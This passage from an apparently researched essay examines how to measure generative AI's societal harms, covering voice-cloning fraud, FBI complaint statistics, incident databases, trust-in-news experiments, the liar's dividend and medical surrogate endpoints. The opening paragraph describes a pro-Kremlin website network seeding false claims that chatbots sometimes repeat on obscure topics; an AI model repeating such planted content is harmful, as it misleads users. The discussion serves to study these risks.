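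The supply of false content can also matter when reliable sources on a subject are scarce. Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, asked chatbots about claims that a network of pro-Kremlin websites had spread. Some commentators had warned that the network was publishing huge numbers of articles to influence chatbots. Only about 5 per cent of the answers repeated the false claims, and about 8 per cent referred to the websites, mostly on obscure subjects that reliable sources had hardly covered. This suggests that the risk is low for most questions, but on obscure subjects a few hundred cheap articles might be enough to get false claims into chatbots' answers, even if no person ever visits the sites.

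Neither side has much direct evidence. Lai and colleagues reviewed 86 articles and reports from 2019 to 2024 about the harms of generative AI to the information environment, and only nine of them claimed to measure any impact. All nine were one-off experiments or surveys, for example of whether people could tell AI content from human content. Lai and colleagues call the relationship between how much content someone produces and how many people it reaches "complex and nonlinear". To measure it, researchers would need data on what people read. Search engines, social networks and chatbot companies record this data but rarely share it.

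## Financial loss and the path from output to victim

Hutiri and colleagues list financial loss as a non-testable harm. The loss from a cloned-voice scam depends on who answers the phone, whether they believe the caller and whether their bank sends the money. Researchers still have better data on fraud than on what people read online, because fraud victims can usually say how much money they lost.

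To work out how much of the loss is due to AI, researchers would need to know how often each of these things happens and how often it would happen without AI. Police complaints and databases of AI incidents provide a little information about the first and almost none about the second.

### Harm pathways

Hutiri and colleagues took the idea of a harm pathway, the chain of events that leads to a harm, from environmental risk assessment. They cite recommendations on controlling malaria-carrying mosquitoes with gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population.

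For AI, they describe a pathway by who is affected and who is responsible. People or organisations can be affected by being the subject of an AI system, interacting with it, suffering due to it or being excluded from it. Those responsible are creators, who invest in training a system, and deployers, who use an existing system with little further training. Either may intend harm, or may cause it while pursuing something else, such as profit or entertainment. None of the 35 incidents involved a speech generator created to do harm.

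In the Newfoundland calls, the subject was the grandchild, whose voice the fraudsters imitated. The grandparent interacted with the fake voice, believed it, and suffered financial loss and psychological distress. The fraudster was an anonymous deployer who intended harm. The software company did not intend harm, but Hutiri and colleagues argue that vendors contribute to fraud when they make voice cloning cheap and easy without adequate safeguards.

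The person deceived by a fake voice is not always the one who loses money. A branch manager in Hong Kong obeyed a fake recording of his boss, and his Japanese employer lost $35 million. A scam may also cause no financial loss. When a caller in the United States pretended to have kidnapped a woman's daughter and demanded a ransom, the recorded harm was psychological distress, with no loss of money.

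This framework shows who took part, but not how often each step succeeds. The entries for the grandparent calls also leave out the bank and the phone company, either of which might have stopped the fraud. Hutiri and colleagues leave such "mediating factors" to future research.

### A worked example

Suppose fraudsters make a million calls in which a cloned voice asks a grandparent for money. Five per cent of the people called engage with the caller, and 2 per cent of those pay an average of $9,000. These numbers are invented, though the payment is close to the $9,400 that a couple in Regina, Canada, nearly lost in one of the 35 incidents.

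| Quantity | Invented value | Result so far | Where real figures might come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls with a cloned voice | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 calls | Phone companies, seized equipment |
| Share of people who engage | 5% | 50,000 conversations | Call lengths, experiments with volunteers |
| Share of those who pay | 2% | 1,000 victims | Banks, surveys of victims |
| Average payment | $9,000 | $9 million lost | Banks, complaints to the police |

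The total loss is the product of the four values:

1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 × $9,000 = $9 million

Now suppose the banks hold large transfers to new recipients for a day. Half of the people who would have paid use the time to phone their grandchild and cancel the transfer. Only 500 people lose money, and the total loss falls to $4.5 million. The voice-cloning model and its scores in every test stay the same.

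Since the values are multiplied, halving any one of them has the same effect. Fewer people might engage if the cloned voices were less convincing. Hutiri and colleagues mention AntiFake, a tool that subtly alters recordings before people post them online so that software cannot clone the voice. It would help only if the grandchild had used it, whereas a bank can protect customers whose relatives have never heard of voice cloning.

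Warnings can also work late in the chain. In 2024 the FBI began contacting people while they were being defrauded through fake cryptocurrency investments. According to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, the FBI has notified more than 8,000 victims and reduced losses by more than $500 million. The $500 million figure is an estimate, since nobody can observe how much these people would have lost if the FBI had not contacted them.

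An output-based test could supply part of one value in the chain. If volunteers mistook a new model's clones for the real speaker more often than an old model's, that would be a reason to expect more people to engage. It would not show how many, because volunteers listening in a quiet room are not under the same stress as a frightened grandparent. It also would not measure the number of calls or what the banks do.

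### How such a calculation can mislead

Small uncertainties in the inputs become a large uncertainty in the result. If each of the four values could be half or twice the figure in the table, the loss could range from about $560,000 to $144 million. A single estimate of $9 million would look much more precise than it is.

The values can also affect one another. If the fraudsters doubled their calls to two million, newspapers might report the scam and more people would hang up. If the share who engage then fell from 5 to 2 per cent, the number of victims would drop from 1,000 to 800 and the loss would drop to $7.2 million. An analyst who changed only the number of calls would have predicted $18 million.

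If 1,000 victims lost an average of $9,000, each may have lost about that much, or 990 may have lost $2,000 each and ten may have lost $702,000 each. In the second case, a delay on transfers above $5,000 could prevent most of the loss without helping the 990.

Fraudsters can also adapt to delays in bank transfers by sending a courier to collect cash or gold from the victim's home. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) attributes $311.8 million in losses to about 725 complaints of this type, or about $430,000 per complaint. A delay that halved fraudulent bank transfers would save less than half the money if some victims paid by courier instead.

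The biggest omission for measuring AI's harm is a comparison with a world without it. Fraudsters can pretend to be a crying grandchild in their own voices. Suppose they would have made the same million calls without cloning, but only 1 per cent of those who engaged would have paid. They would still have taken $4.5 million, so cloning added the other $4.5 million. If they could have made only 200,000 calls because they had to do the talking themselves, then at the same payment rate they would have taken $900,000, and cloning added $8.1 million. Victims lose $9 million in both cases, so their losses alone cannot show how much cloning added.

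### What the FBI counts

The best-known real figure for AI fraud comes from the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), the FBI's website for reporting online crime. In 2025 it received 22,364 complaints that the FBI classed as related to AI, with losses of $893 million. It received about a million complaints in all, with losses of $20.877 billion, so AI-related complaints made up 2.2 per cent of the total and 4.3 per cent of losses.

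Investment fraud made up $632 million of the AI total. The FBI describes criminals using AI to hold thousands of different conversations at once, and to make fake videos in which celebrities or chief executives recommend an investment. Calls from supposed relatives in distress, including the grandparent scam, cost victims just over $5 million. That is less than 1 per cent of the reported losses, although cloned voices of grandchildren are among the most familiar examples of AI fraud.

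The average AI complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, almost twice the average of $20,699 for all complaints. This is partly because investment fraud, which causes unusually large losses, made up about a fifth of the AI complaints but only 7 per cent of all complaints, so the gap does not show that AI makes fraud twice as profitable. Among investment complaints, the average loss was $145,000 when the complaint mentioned AI and $118,500 overall, a difference of 22 per cent. Even this difference could have arisen because people who lost more wrote longer complaints and were more likely to mention AI.

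The detailed figures are also somewhat inconsistent. The FBI assigns each complaint one crime type, yet its breakdown of AI complaints by type adds up to 13,496 complaints and $799 million, well short of the totals. It also gives two different counts of complaints involving both AI and cryptocurrency, 7,623 and 8,712. The headline figures are probably about right as a record of what people reported, but comparisons between types of fraud are less reliable.

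### Losses that victims do not connect with AI

The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" if it mentions artificial intelligence. The news site Shadow AI Watch quotes the bureau as saying that it identifies these complaints from victims' statements and the keywords they use. A victim who never suspected AI would probably not mention it, so the complaint would not get the label.

Victims notice some uses of AI more easily than others. In business email compromise, criminals pose as an executive or supplier and tell an employee to send money. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for 1 per cent of losses from this crime, compared with 7 per cent of losses from investment fraud. AI may be less common in business email compromise, but an employee also has little chance of telling whether a chatbot wrote a request to pay an invoice. A victim is more likely to suspect AI after seeing a video of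 a celebrity promising huge returns.

People aged 60 or over mentioned AI in 1.6 per cent of their complaints, compared with 2.4 per cent for everyone else. Criminals may use AI less often against older people, or older people may be less likely to recognise it. The complaints don't show which explanation is correct, and the two would call for different responses.

According to the FBI, investment fraud as a whole cost more than $8 billion, and the AI-related part cost $632 million. The gap doesn't demonstrate the FBI's conclusion that many victims are unaware how far AI may be involved. The same gap would appear if AI played a part in most investment fraud and few victims noticed, or if it played a part in 7 per cent and every victim noticed. Other evidence, such as chat records seized from the criminals, would be needed to decide between these explanations.

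### Losses that would have happened anyway

The opposite error is to attribute the whole loss to AI whenever a criminal used it. Organised gangs in Southeast Asia run most cryptocurrency investment scams, and the FBI reports that they use victims of human trafficking as forced labour. These gangs already have people to write messages. A chatbot may help those workers reach more targets or write better English, but the gangs would have stolen some of the money without it.

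AI can also increase a loss without causing all of it. Suppose a woman would have sent $20,000 to a fake investment site after talking to a human fraudster, but sends $50,000 after also seeing an AI-generated fake video of a famous investor. AI is responsible for the extra $30,000, but her complaint would add the full $50,000 to the total for AI-related losses.

The rise in total losses doesn't show how much AI contributes. Losses reported to the centre rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that period. They then doubled again by 2025, so losses grew faster before chatbots became common than afterwards. This shows that losses can rise very quickly for reasons other than AI, but it doesn't prove that AI had little effect, since growth might have slowed more without it.

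There is also no trend in AI complaints to study yet. The FBI's tables for older victims show that it did not record the AI label in 2023 or 2024. If the number of AI complaints rises in 2026, criminals may be using AI more, or the public may have become quicker to suspect it.

### Whether the figure is a floor

SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling", and other commentators have treated it as a minimum. Whether they are right depends on what they want to measure.

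The figure is a plausible minimum for the money lost in frauds where criminals used AI, because many victims never report the crime and others don't know that AI was involved. It isn't a guaranteed minimum, because a reference to AI doesn't prove that anybody used it. A complaint about an "AI trading robot" would fit the FBI's definition even if the robot didn't exist and a person wrote every message. Victims can also mistake a human voice for a cloned one, and the local newspaper described the Regina call only as a "possible" AI voice scam. Unreported and unrecognised cases probably outweigh these mistakes, but nobody has measured either.

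The FBI's figure has no such support as a minimum for the losses that AI caused. Suppose criminals used AI in frauds that cost $2 billion, more than twice that figure. If victims would have lost 80 per cent of that money without AI, then AI caused $400 million of losses, less than half the FBI's figure. If they would have lost only 20 per cent, AI caused $1.6 billion, and the complaints are compatible with either amount.

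A larger estimate has the same problem. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America estimated the true cost of online crime in 2025 at $148.2 billion and the cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. Both figures, and the federation's estimate for crimes involving cryptocurrency, are about seven times the FBI's. The federation seems to have applied the same multiplier for unreported crime to every category. If so, it assumed that victims of AI fraud are as likely to report it as victims of other online crimes, and it did not correct for victims who failed to notice AI or for losses that would have happened without it.

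To estimate how much AI adds to financial losses, researchers would need to compare similar groups of criminals or potential victims who differ in their exposure to AI. For instance, a popular voice cloner might start requiring proof of consent in one country before others. If losses to fake distress calls then fell in that country but not elsewhere, the difference would be evidence of how much the product had contributed. But fraudsters could switch to another cloner or call from abroad, so a small difference would not show that voice cloning was harmless.

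### What incident databases record

Incident databases cover a wider range of harms than police complaints do. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, a Carnegie Mellon University study, combined two public databases, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, and kept the 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. It is the largest hand-coded study of generative AI incidents discussed here.

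Two researchers practised on a random tenth of the incidents, then coded the rest separately and discussed every disagreement until they agreed. For each incident, they recorded who was harmed, everything that had gone wrong in the technology or in how people used it, and up to two types of harm, choosing the most severe if there were more.

If a report didn't make clear whether anyone had been harmed, the researchers assumed that someone had been. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, and the researchers coded it as though the decision had been wrong. Their counts therefore combine actual and possible harms. Hutiri and colleagues also combined the two when they recorded financial loss in a case where journalists had stolen nothing.

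Most of the incidents harmed people or organisations that had not used the AI system. Malicious use was the most common cause, with 198 incidents, while 56 involved a hallucination. By contrast, an earlier study of 639 incidents with all kinds of AI found that most of the harm was unintended and fell on the person using the system. The Carnegie Mellon researchers conclude that tests of a model's capabilities mostly address harms to users. This may be too pessimistic, since testing whether a voice-cloning tool checks for consent could help protect people who never use it. But their conclusion fits the fraud example, in which the victim neither chose the software nor saw its terms of use.

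Harms often required more than one failure. When lawyers submitted invented cases to a court, a chatbot had made up the cases and a lawyer had failed to check them. The researchers suggest that preventing either failure might have prevented the harm, just as a bank can stop a fraud that began with a convincing voice.

Impersonation or identity theft was the most common harm, with 108 entries, and 52 entries concerned loss of money or earnings. Only ten concerned pollution of the information ecosystem, six erosion of trust in public information, and four loss of trust in institutions. Another 58 entries are labelled "loss of confidence/trust", but the researchers class these as damage to reputation.

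This does not show that impersonation does ten times as much damage, or even that it is ten times as common. Both databases define an incident as a single event, which under the AIAAIC definition must also be sudden. A fake video of a chief executive fits that definition well, but a gradual increase in unreliable web pages does not, because it does not happen on a particular day. The researchers acknowledge that such cumulative harms are unlikely to appear in their data, and they chose not to guess which incidents might contribute to them.

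The coding rules probably lowered the counts further. A fake recording of a politician could count as impersonation, political manipulation and erosion of trust, but the researchers could record only two of the three. Hutiri and colleagues had no such limit, and found erosion of trust in six of their 35 incidents, or 17 per cent. The Carnegie Mellon researchers found it in six of 499, or about 1 per cent. Some of this difference must come from the incidents themselves, since fake speech is especially suited to imitating politicians. Still, a percentage that varies this much between two careful studies is a poor guide to how much trust the public has lost.

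Incident databases are also a poor guide to the amount of fraud. In 2025 alone, the FBI received about 430 times as many complaints mentioning AI as the study has entries for financial loss. Journalists are more likely to report a deepfake that costs a company millions than a call that costs a pensioner $2,000. A single entry can also cover many crimes, and one of Hutiri and colleagues' entries covers eight incidents in Newfoundland.

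The databases are more useful for discovering pathways to harm than for measuring how common each one is. The Carnegie Mellon researchers had to add a category for "overburdening ecosystems" after finding cases such as magazines that closed submissions because they were overwhelmed by AI-written stories. One well-documented case is enough to show that this can happen, and other editors can learn from it what to prepare for. But neither database would include a reader who hears about so many fake recordings that she gradually stops believing genuine ones, because there is no single event to record.

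## Erosion of public trust

Incident databases may miss a gradual loss of trust, but researchers can ask people what they believe. They can also show people a fake, or a politician's claim that something is fake, and see whether their answers change. People do not always act in line with what they say about trust, so the best studies measure both their answers and their behavior.

### Trust and trustworthiness

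Trust is an attitude, and someone who trusts a newspaper is willing to believe what it prints and act on it. The newspaper's trustworthiness is how reliably it prints the truth.

Suppose a local paper gets 95 of every 100 stories right. If its readers start to doubt it because they have heard about deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, recordings or videos) on social media, they lose good information, and the fall in trust harms them. Now suppose the paper replaces its reporters with a chatbot that invents quotations, and readers justifiably trust it less once they find out. The paper's decline has harmed them, and they would be worse off if they kept trusting it.

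A fall in trust is a harm only when it is unwarranted, meaning that trust has fallen further than trustworthiness. Trust surveys measure only people's attitudes. To find out whether a fall in trust in the news was warranted, researchers would also have to check whether the news had become less accurate.

People may also trust or distrust a single item, such as a recording of a mayor insulting a constituent, the source, such as the radio station that broadcast it, the news media in general, or institutions such as the city council and the courts. A listener can decide that one recording is fake and still trust the station, and someone who tells a pollster that the media lie may still believe the weekly paper. Evidence that trust in one of these has fallen is therefore weak evidence that trust in the others has.

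### General doubt

General doubt starts when someone learns that AI can make pictures they can't tell from real ones by looking, either because a fake fooled them or because they read about someone it fooled. They become less willing to believe any picture, including genuine ones, and may then come to doubt the outlets that publish pictures.

Whether greater scepticism makes people worse informed depends on how much of what they see is false. Suppose a reader sees 200 news items, of which 190 are true and ten are false. She believes 70 per cent of the true ones and 30 per cent of the false ones, so she judges 140 items correctly. After reading about deepfakes, she believes 60 per cent of the true ones and 20 per cent of the false ones. She now judges only 122 correctly, because she rejects one more false item but also 19 more true ones. If half of the items had been false, she would have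 judged 140 correctly both before and after.

The lopsided mixture, with mostly genuine news, is probably closer to most people's experience. *Echoes of Doubt*, a study of whether teaching people about generative AI helps them tell genuine news from false, cites research that found people encounter misinformation online less often than commonly assumed. Public concern about misinformation is still fairly high.

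### A newspaper's quiz about AI images

The best evidence on general doubt comes from a field experiment with readers of *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German daily. In the experiment, reported in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026), 17,199 readers, 94 per cent of them subscribers, took one of two online quizzes in February and March 2025.

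The researchers randomly assigned each reader one of two quizzes. One showed three pairs of pictures and asked which picture in each pair was AI-generated. The other showed genuine photographs, including the originals of the AI versions, and asked which countries the photographer had taken them in. Readers got 28 per cent of the answers right in the AI quiz and 88 per cent in the geography quiz.

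| Outcome | Effect of the AI quiz, compared with the geography quiz |
|---|---|
| Concern about misinformation | Up 0.31 standard deviations |
| Trust in *Süddeutsche Zeitung* | Down 0.019 points, from about 2.9 on a scale that ends at 3 |
| Daily visits to the paper's pages in the next three days | Up 2.5% |
| Subscribers remaining after five months | Up about 1.1 percentage points |
| Concern and trust in a different sample, February 2026 | No detectable effect |

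(A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary. Political psychologists often call an effect of 0.1 small and one of 0.2 medium.)

Trust in Germany's public broadcasters, the tabloid *Bild*, X, Instagram and TikTok also fell slightly. Yet readers who had just come to trust *Süddeutsche Zeitung* a little less visited it more and were about a third less likely to cancel their subscriptions. Few subscribers cancel in any five months, so the difference comes to a few dozen people in a sample of about 6,000. The extra visits came mainly from people who already read the paper heavily, and after the first five days they were no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

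Campante and colleagues explain the result with a model in which AI makes every source less reliable, but a good newspaper can limit the damage by checking what it prints. Suppose, using invented numbers, that errors rise from 2 to 3 per 100 newspaper stories and from 10 to 20 per 100 social media posts. Readers are right to trust both a little less. But the newspaper used to have eight fewer errors per 100 items than social media and now has 17 fewer, so it has become more useful to them.

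A survey of trust alone would have missed this and shown a small harm to the newspaper. The experiment does not show that the lost trust was unwarranted, because the researchers didn't measure whether the paper's accuracy had changed. It also provides little evidence about people who don't rely on any newspaper, since its participants gave *Süddeutsche Zeitung* nearly the highest possible score for trust and most of them paid for it. Someone who distrusts every outlet might respond to the same quiz by giving up on news.

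The quiz raised concern without deceiving anybody. Its AI pictures were harmless, so an evaluator who examined them before release would have had no reason to object. Concern rose more than three times as much among readers who found the quiz hard as among those who did not, which suggests they were reacting to their inability to tell the pictures apart. However, the researchers could not assign difficulty at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Any good image generator could have supplied the pictures, and a newspaper article about deepfakes might have had a similar effect without using any pictures.

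### Labels on AI-written news

Labels on AI-generated content would save readers from guessing whether an AI wrote an article, but readers still couldn't tell from the label whether the article is true.

Toff and Simon (2023) tested AI labels in a survey experiment with AI-generated articles. Americans who saw a label considered the news less trustworthy, but they did not rate the articles as less accurate or less fair. Most of this loss of trust disappeared when the articles listed their sources.

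If the articles were accurate, the label made people trust good information less. Some caution about AI-written news may still be reasonable, since Russell and colleagues found errors in far more AI-written newspaper articles than human-written ones. As with general doubt, a label that lowers belief in true and false articles equally helps readers only if a large enough share of the labelled articles is false. It also doesn't warn readers about false stories written by people.

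### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron use the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a guilty person gets by dismissing real evidence as fake. In 2017, recordings emerged of Jim Fouts, an American mayor, making derogatory comments about women and Black people. Fouts called them "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were real.

Such a claim can work on a listener who is trying to be reasonable. When she hears a recording like this, she has to weigh how likely it is to exist if the mayor said these things against how likely it is if he did not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives

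odds of guilt after the recording = odds before × (chance of a recording if guilty ÷ chance of a recording if innocent)

Suppose that before hearing the recording, a listener puts the odds that the mayor talks like this at 1 to 4, a 20 per cent chance. She thinks a real recording would surface for one in ten guilty mayors, and a fake for one in 1,000 innocent ones. The recording therefore multiplies her odds by 100, to 25 to 1, which makes her 96 per cent sure of his guilt.

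The mayor then says that anybody can fake a voice these days. If this persuades her that a fake would surface for one in 20 innocent mayors, the recording only doubles her original odds to 1:2, which makes her 33 per cent sure. The recording is the same and nobody has faked anything, so the mayor's claim has changed only her estimate of how common fakes are.

Someone can dismiss a real recording as fake without using any AI model, as long as the audience has heard about convincing fakes. Every capable model adds a little to that awareness, as does every news report about one. If the developer of the best voice cloner withdrew it, the excuse would be about as plausible the next day. An evaluator could not test for this harm before a model's release, because there may be no output to test.

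A politician can also blame the story on opponents and a hostile press, which gives supporters a reason to rally behind the politician regardless of what they believe about fakes. Fouts did this too, accusing his opponents of trying to hijack a Martin Luther King Day ceremony.

### Experiments with false claims of fakery

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested both routes in five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians (two Democrats and two Republicans) had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark.

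In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw an invented statement that the story was false. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents. Participants said whether they would support the politician, defend them, vote for them and donate to them. Two of the experiments also showed some people the scandal on video, and the politician then called the video a deepfake.

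The false claims increased support for the politician when the reports were written, by an average of 0.17 standard deviations when the politician appealed to uncertainty and 0.21 when they blamed opponents. In the first experiment, about 44 per cent of people who saw no response opposed the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who saw a false claim. Supporters of the other party also became more favourable towards the politician, which the researchers had not expected.

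The claims had no detectable effect in three of the four video comparisons. In the fourth, from November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Schiff and colleagues suggest that people had become more familiar with deepfakes by then, or that emotions were strong just after the midterm elections. They also point out that calling a video a deepfake implies that someone made the effort to fake it, while calling a story false does not. Part of the difference between the video and text results may therefore come from the wording.

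Fear of deepfakes inspired the idea of the liar's dividend, but the effect appeared most reliably for written stories, where the politician did not mention AI. It may not depend much on talk of misinformation. In one experiment, the appeal to uncertainty did better than an apology by 0.10 standard deviations, but its lead of 0.06 over a plain denial could easily have been chance. Politicians have always been able to deny things, and the experiment could not test whether plain denials also work better now that people expect fakes.

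Three experiments found no significant effect on whether people believed the story. But when a later one asked more directly whether the politician had made the remark, the share who agreed fell from 44 per cent to about 35 per cent. Some of the extra support may therefore come from people who still believe the story but admire the politician for fighting back.

Trust in the media was not detectably different when the politician called the story fake than when the politician stayed silent. It was 0.12 standard deviations lower after the politician called the story fake than after an apology, but it was nearly as low after a plain denial. An apology confirms that the journalists were right, so the apology may have raised trust rather than the other responses lowering it. Trust also had little room to fall, since only 23 to 33 per cent of those who saw no response said they trusted the media.

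These experiments probably favour the false claim, because participants saw it immediately after the scandal. Real voters may also hear a correction, and when the researchers added a fact-check in one experiment, the politician's gain almost disappeared. On the other hand, the last experiments took place in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. Convincing AI video has become far easier to make since then, so genuine video may now offer less protection against a false denial.

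### What surveys show about trust in news

The Reuters Institute at Oxford University surveyed about 97,500 people in 48 markets for its *Digital News Report 2026*. Thirty-seven per cent said they trusted most news most of the time, down from 40 per cent in each of the previous three years and the lowest share since the institute began asking in 2015. Trust fell significantly in 29 markets, and in the United States it dropped five points to 25 per cent.

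Over the same year, the share of people worried about what is real and what is fake online rose by four points to 62 per cent, and by at least that much in every Western European market. The institute mentions deepfakes and low-quality AI content among the reasons. Only 20 per cent of people trusted the answers they got from AI chatbots, although the share using chatbots for news every week had grown from 7 to 10 per cent. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), based on an earlier survey of six countries, found that people expected a bigger role for AI would make news cheaper and faster to produce, but less transparent and less trustworthy.

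Trust in news fell most in countries with divisive elections, political instability or attacks on journalists, including the Philippines, Thailand, Peru and Poland. The institute also points to a long decline in trust in governments and parliaments, which may carry over to the press. Because these factors could also explain the fall in trust in news, the findings above do not show that AI caused it.

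Trust in news can fall without anyone changing their mind about any source. The institute found that 22 per cent of people trust news on social media. Suppose 50 per cent trust the news they get directly from newspapers and broadcasters. If people get 60 per cent of their news directly and the rest from social media, and answer the survey by averaging over everything they see, overall trust will be about 39 per cent. If the direct share drops to 50 per cent, overall trust falls to 36 per cent. The institute thinks a shift of this kind explains part of the decline. In the five countries where overall trust fell most, trust in individual news brands fell much less, as one would expect if people still trusted their usual brands but saw less of them.

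To separate AI's contribution from other influences, researchers would need to know what people's trust rested on before generative AI, and then track both the trust and its sources over time. Lai and colleagues consider an attitude as general as trust in democracy very hard to measure this way, because researchers would have to rule out or hold constant so many other influences. Most countries also have no baseline from before generative AI, and researchers can't collect one retroactively.

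Experiments avoid the problem of competing causes by assigning people at random, but they measure a narrower effect. The quiz in *Süddeutsche Zeitung* took about four minutes, and readers in the comparison group had lived through the same years of deepfakes as everyone else. The experiment therefore measured the effect of one more reminder, not the effect of living in a world full of AI images. Repeated reminders might wear down people's trust, or people might stop noticing them, so multiplying the effect of one quiz by the number of fakes a person sees in a decade would give only a guess at the long-term effect.

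### Whether people will stop believing digital evidence

In *The Generative AI Paradox*, Emilio Ferrara (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, argues that as synthetic content becomes ubiquitous and harder to distinguish from real content, societies "may rationally move toward discounting digital evidence altogether". This prediction goes further than any of the studies above can directly support. People could believe convincing fakes or believe nothing, and Ferrara thinks both errors would help anyone with something to hide. Establishing the truth would also take more time and money, which he calls an "epistemic tax".

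The word "rationally" matters because a rational discount would be warranted. In the mayor example, the listener should give a recording less weight if fakes really are more common. But she should ignore it completely only if a recording were as likely to surface for an innocent mayor as for a guilty one. Even when she thought that one innocent mayor in 20 would be the victim of a fake, the recording raised her estimate of the probability that the mayor was guilty from 20 to 33 per cent. If fakes are much rarer than she thinks, she discounts the recording too much, which benefits the mayor.

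She can also ask where the recording came from. A station that checks its recordings will share fewer fakes than an anonymous account, so she has reason to discount the account much more heavily. Ferrara similarly predicts that people will rely more on authenticated channels. He recommends that institutions base their trust on procedures that someone can audit rather than on whether something looks genuine.

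The findings so far fit this selective doubt better than a rejection of all digital evidence. The German readers went back to a newspaper they knew. Trust in individual news brands has held up better than trust in news overall. In the experiments on scandals, about 35 per cent of people still believed a written report after the politician had called it false, and most denials of video evidence had no effect. However, none of these studies followed the same people through years of exposure, and the tests with video are at least four years old.

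Selective doubt could still do a lot of harm to people whose evidence doesn't come through a trusted channel. Unlike a newspaper, a tenant who photographs mould in her bedroom has nobody to vouch for the picture. If landlords and tribunals start to assume that such pictures are fake, she may have to pay an expert to prove what a photograph alone used to prove. Ferrara notes that this burden would fall hardest on people without lawyers or specialised tools. As an example of everyday suspicion, he cites companies that have responded to AI-generated receipts by running automated checks on expense claims.

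Ferrara makes predictions that others could test, though he offers no measurements of his own. He expects authenticated channels to be used more, corrections to take longer to reach people, institutions to spend more on verification, and more public figures to dismiss evidence as fake during major events.

Courts may be the easiest place to look for people dismissing genuine evidence as fake, because courts keep records. Lai and colleagues suggest comparing how often defendants won acquittal by arguing that media evidence was fabricated, before and after generative AI became available. A rise would show that the argument had become more effective, but not that guilty people were benefiting, because some of the rejected evidence might really be fake. Someone would still have to find out how much of it was genuine.

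## Whether indirect measures can stand in for a test of societal harm

Nobody can count acquittals until people have been using a model for years. A developer might reply that evaluators don't need to wait. Doctors treat high blood pressure before a patient has a stroke because it predicts strokes. If evaluators can measure something before release that predicts a societal harm equally well, they can test for that instead.

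This objection is consistent with the whole argument from context. Even if test results do not determine harm, they could still serve as a proxy for it, because a proxy only has to predict harm. Medical researchers have learned from hard experience that good proxies are difficult to tell from bad ones.

### What a proxy has to do

In medicine, a proxy of this kind is called a surrogate endpoint. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of tumour response, which can stand in for survival. Surrogates make trials shorter, smaller and cheaper. Depending on the disease and the definition, 20 to 78 per cent of trials use one as their main outcome.

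The best-known failure of an indirect measure concerned irregular heartbeats. Fleming and DeMets report in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* that irregular heartbeats are associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of dying from heart complications. Doctors expected suppressing them after a heart attack to save lives. Three drugs suppressed them well, and more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took one of these drugs, although no trial had shown that they helped anyone live longer.

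The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats also reduce deaths after a heart attack. Researchers randomly assigned 1,498 heart-attack patients whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress to take either a placebo or one of two such drugs. The drugs had the intended effect on the heartbeat, but after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking them had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo, which is more than double the death rate.

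Fleming and DeMets conclude that "a correlate does not a surrogate make". Irregular beats did predict death, but what matters is whether a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. For AI, suppose that replacing one model with another changes the proxy by ΔP and the harm by ΔH. The simplest useful proxy would satisfy

ΔH ≈ k × ΔP

where k stays about the same from one model to the next. If k varies widely or changes sign, as it did in CAST, the proxy is useless or worse. The German newspaper quiz produced a mild version of this reversal, since readers trusted the paper slightly less afterwards but were more likely to keep their subscriptions.

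Fleming and DeMets say a surrogate most often fails because the treatment also affects the outcome in some way that nobody anticipated. Cholesterol was a bad guide to total deaths in 50 trials of cholesterol-lowering diets and drugs. Cholesterol fell by an average of 10 per cent and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9 per cent, but deaths from other causes rose by 24 per cent and total deaths by 1 per cent. Cholesterol was a good guide for a later drug, simvastatin, which lowered it by 25 per cent and total deaths by 30 per cent.

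Doctors can also read too much into a surrogate's failure. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of one of the drugs tested in CAST, argues that doctors wrongly applied the trial's warning to heart conditions it had not studied. *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures* (Buyse, 2011) suggests that the first formal definition of a valid surrogate was so strict that it may have made people too pessimistic about finding one.

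Researchers validate a surrogate by combining many trials that measured both the surrogate and the true outcome, according to teaching slides from the University of Washington. Doing the same for AI would require a proxy score and a figure for the harm caused by each of many models, but the harm figure is usually missing.

### From a changed opinion to a changed election

Persuasion is the proxy with the most data. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked 76,977 British adults to discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Conversations with a model instructed to persuade moved their ratings an average of 9.4 points more than conversations without persuasion.

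A model's size was a poor guide to how persuasive it was. Training with ten times as much computing power added an estimated 1.6 points, but two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point, while telling it to use facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points with a basic instruction to 10.6.

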